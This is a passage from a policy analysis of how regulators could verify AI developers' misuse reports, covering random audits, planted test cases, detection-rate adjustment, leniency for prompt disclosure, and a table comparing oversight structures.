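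A better compromise would be to ask every developer for the standard form and audit the largest developers each year. The regulator could also audit a few small developers chosen at random, and pay for those audits from an industry levy. Each small developer would then face a modest chance of being audited, rather than the certain expense of an audit. Planted tests also suit small developers, because the testers do most of the work.

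Developers that detect and report more misuse can look worse than those that detect less. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 operations misusing their models. The first detects 600, the second detects 100, and both report all they detect. A journalist who compares the reports will conclude that the first developer's models attract six times as much misuse.

Publishing sensitivity next to the count removes much of this problem. If planted tests show that the first developer catches 60% of such operations and the second 10%, the estimated total is about 1,000 for each, and the first developer correctly looks better because it catches more of them. The estimate for the second would be much less certain, because a small change in a low detection rate greatly changes the total.

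Regulators can also treat misuse cases that a company discloses more leniently than those it conceals. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting developers from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. This protection should not prevent victims from suing. It should end if an auditor or employee reveals a case that the developer knew about and withheld, which would make withholding a case riskier than reporting it.

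| Structure | Are the reported cases true? | How much is missing? | Was the developer prompt? | Are its conclusions sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government database | Only where someone else reports the same case | No, unless others report cases the developer left out | Yes, if the developer gives honest dates | Partly, because researchers can look for patterns |
| Audit of published figures | No | No | Partly, if the figures include dates | Only whether the arithmetic is right |
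| Audit of case files | Mostly, though it may not settle who the user was | Only cases the developer investigated and wrongly withheld | Yes, from the original logs | Partly |
| Planted test cases | No | Yes, for misuse that resembles the tests | Yes, for the time taken to detect and act | Partly, by separating more misuse from better detection |
| Clearing house | Yes, where independent evidence matches | Roughly, from the overlap between lists | Yes, by recording who knew first | Partly, by removing duplicates |
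| Secure access for researchers | Partly, if they can read the original records | Partly, if the data include dismissed cases | Partly | Yes, if the data are complete |
| Protected channels | Can expose particular false claims | Can expose particular hidden cases | Can expose particular delays | Can reveal doubts among the staff |
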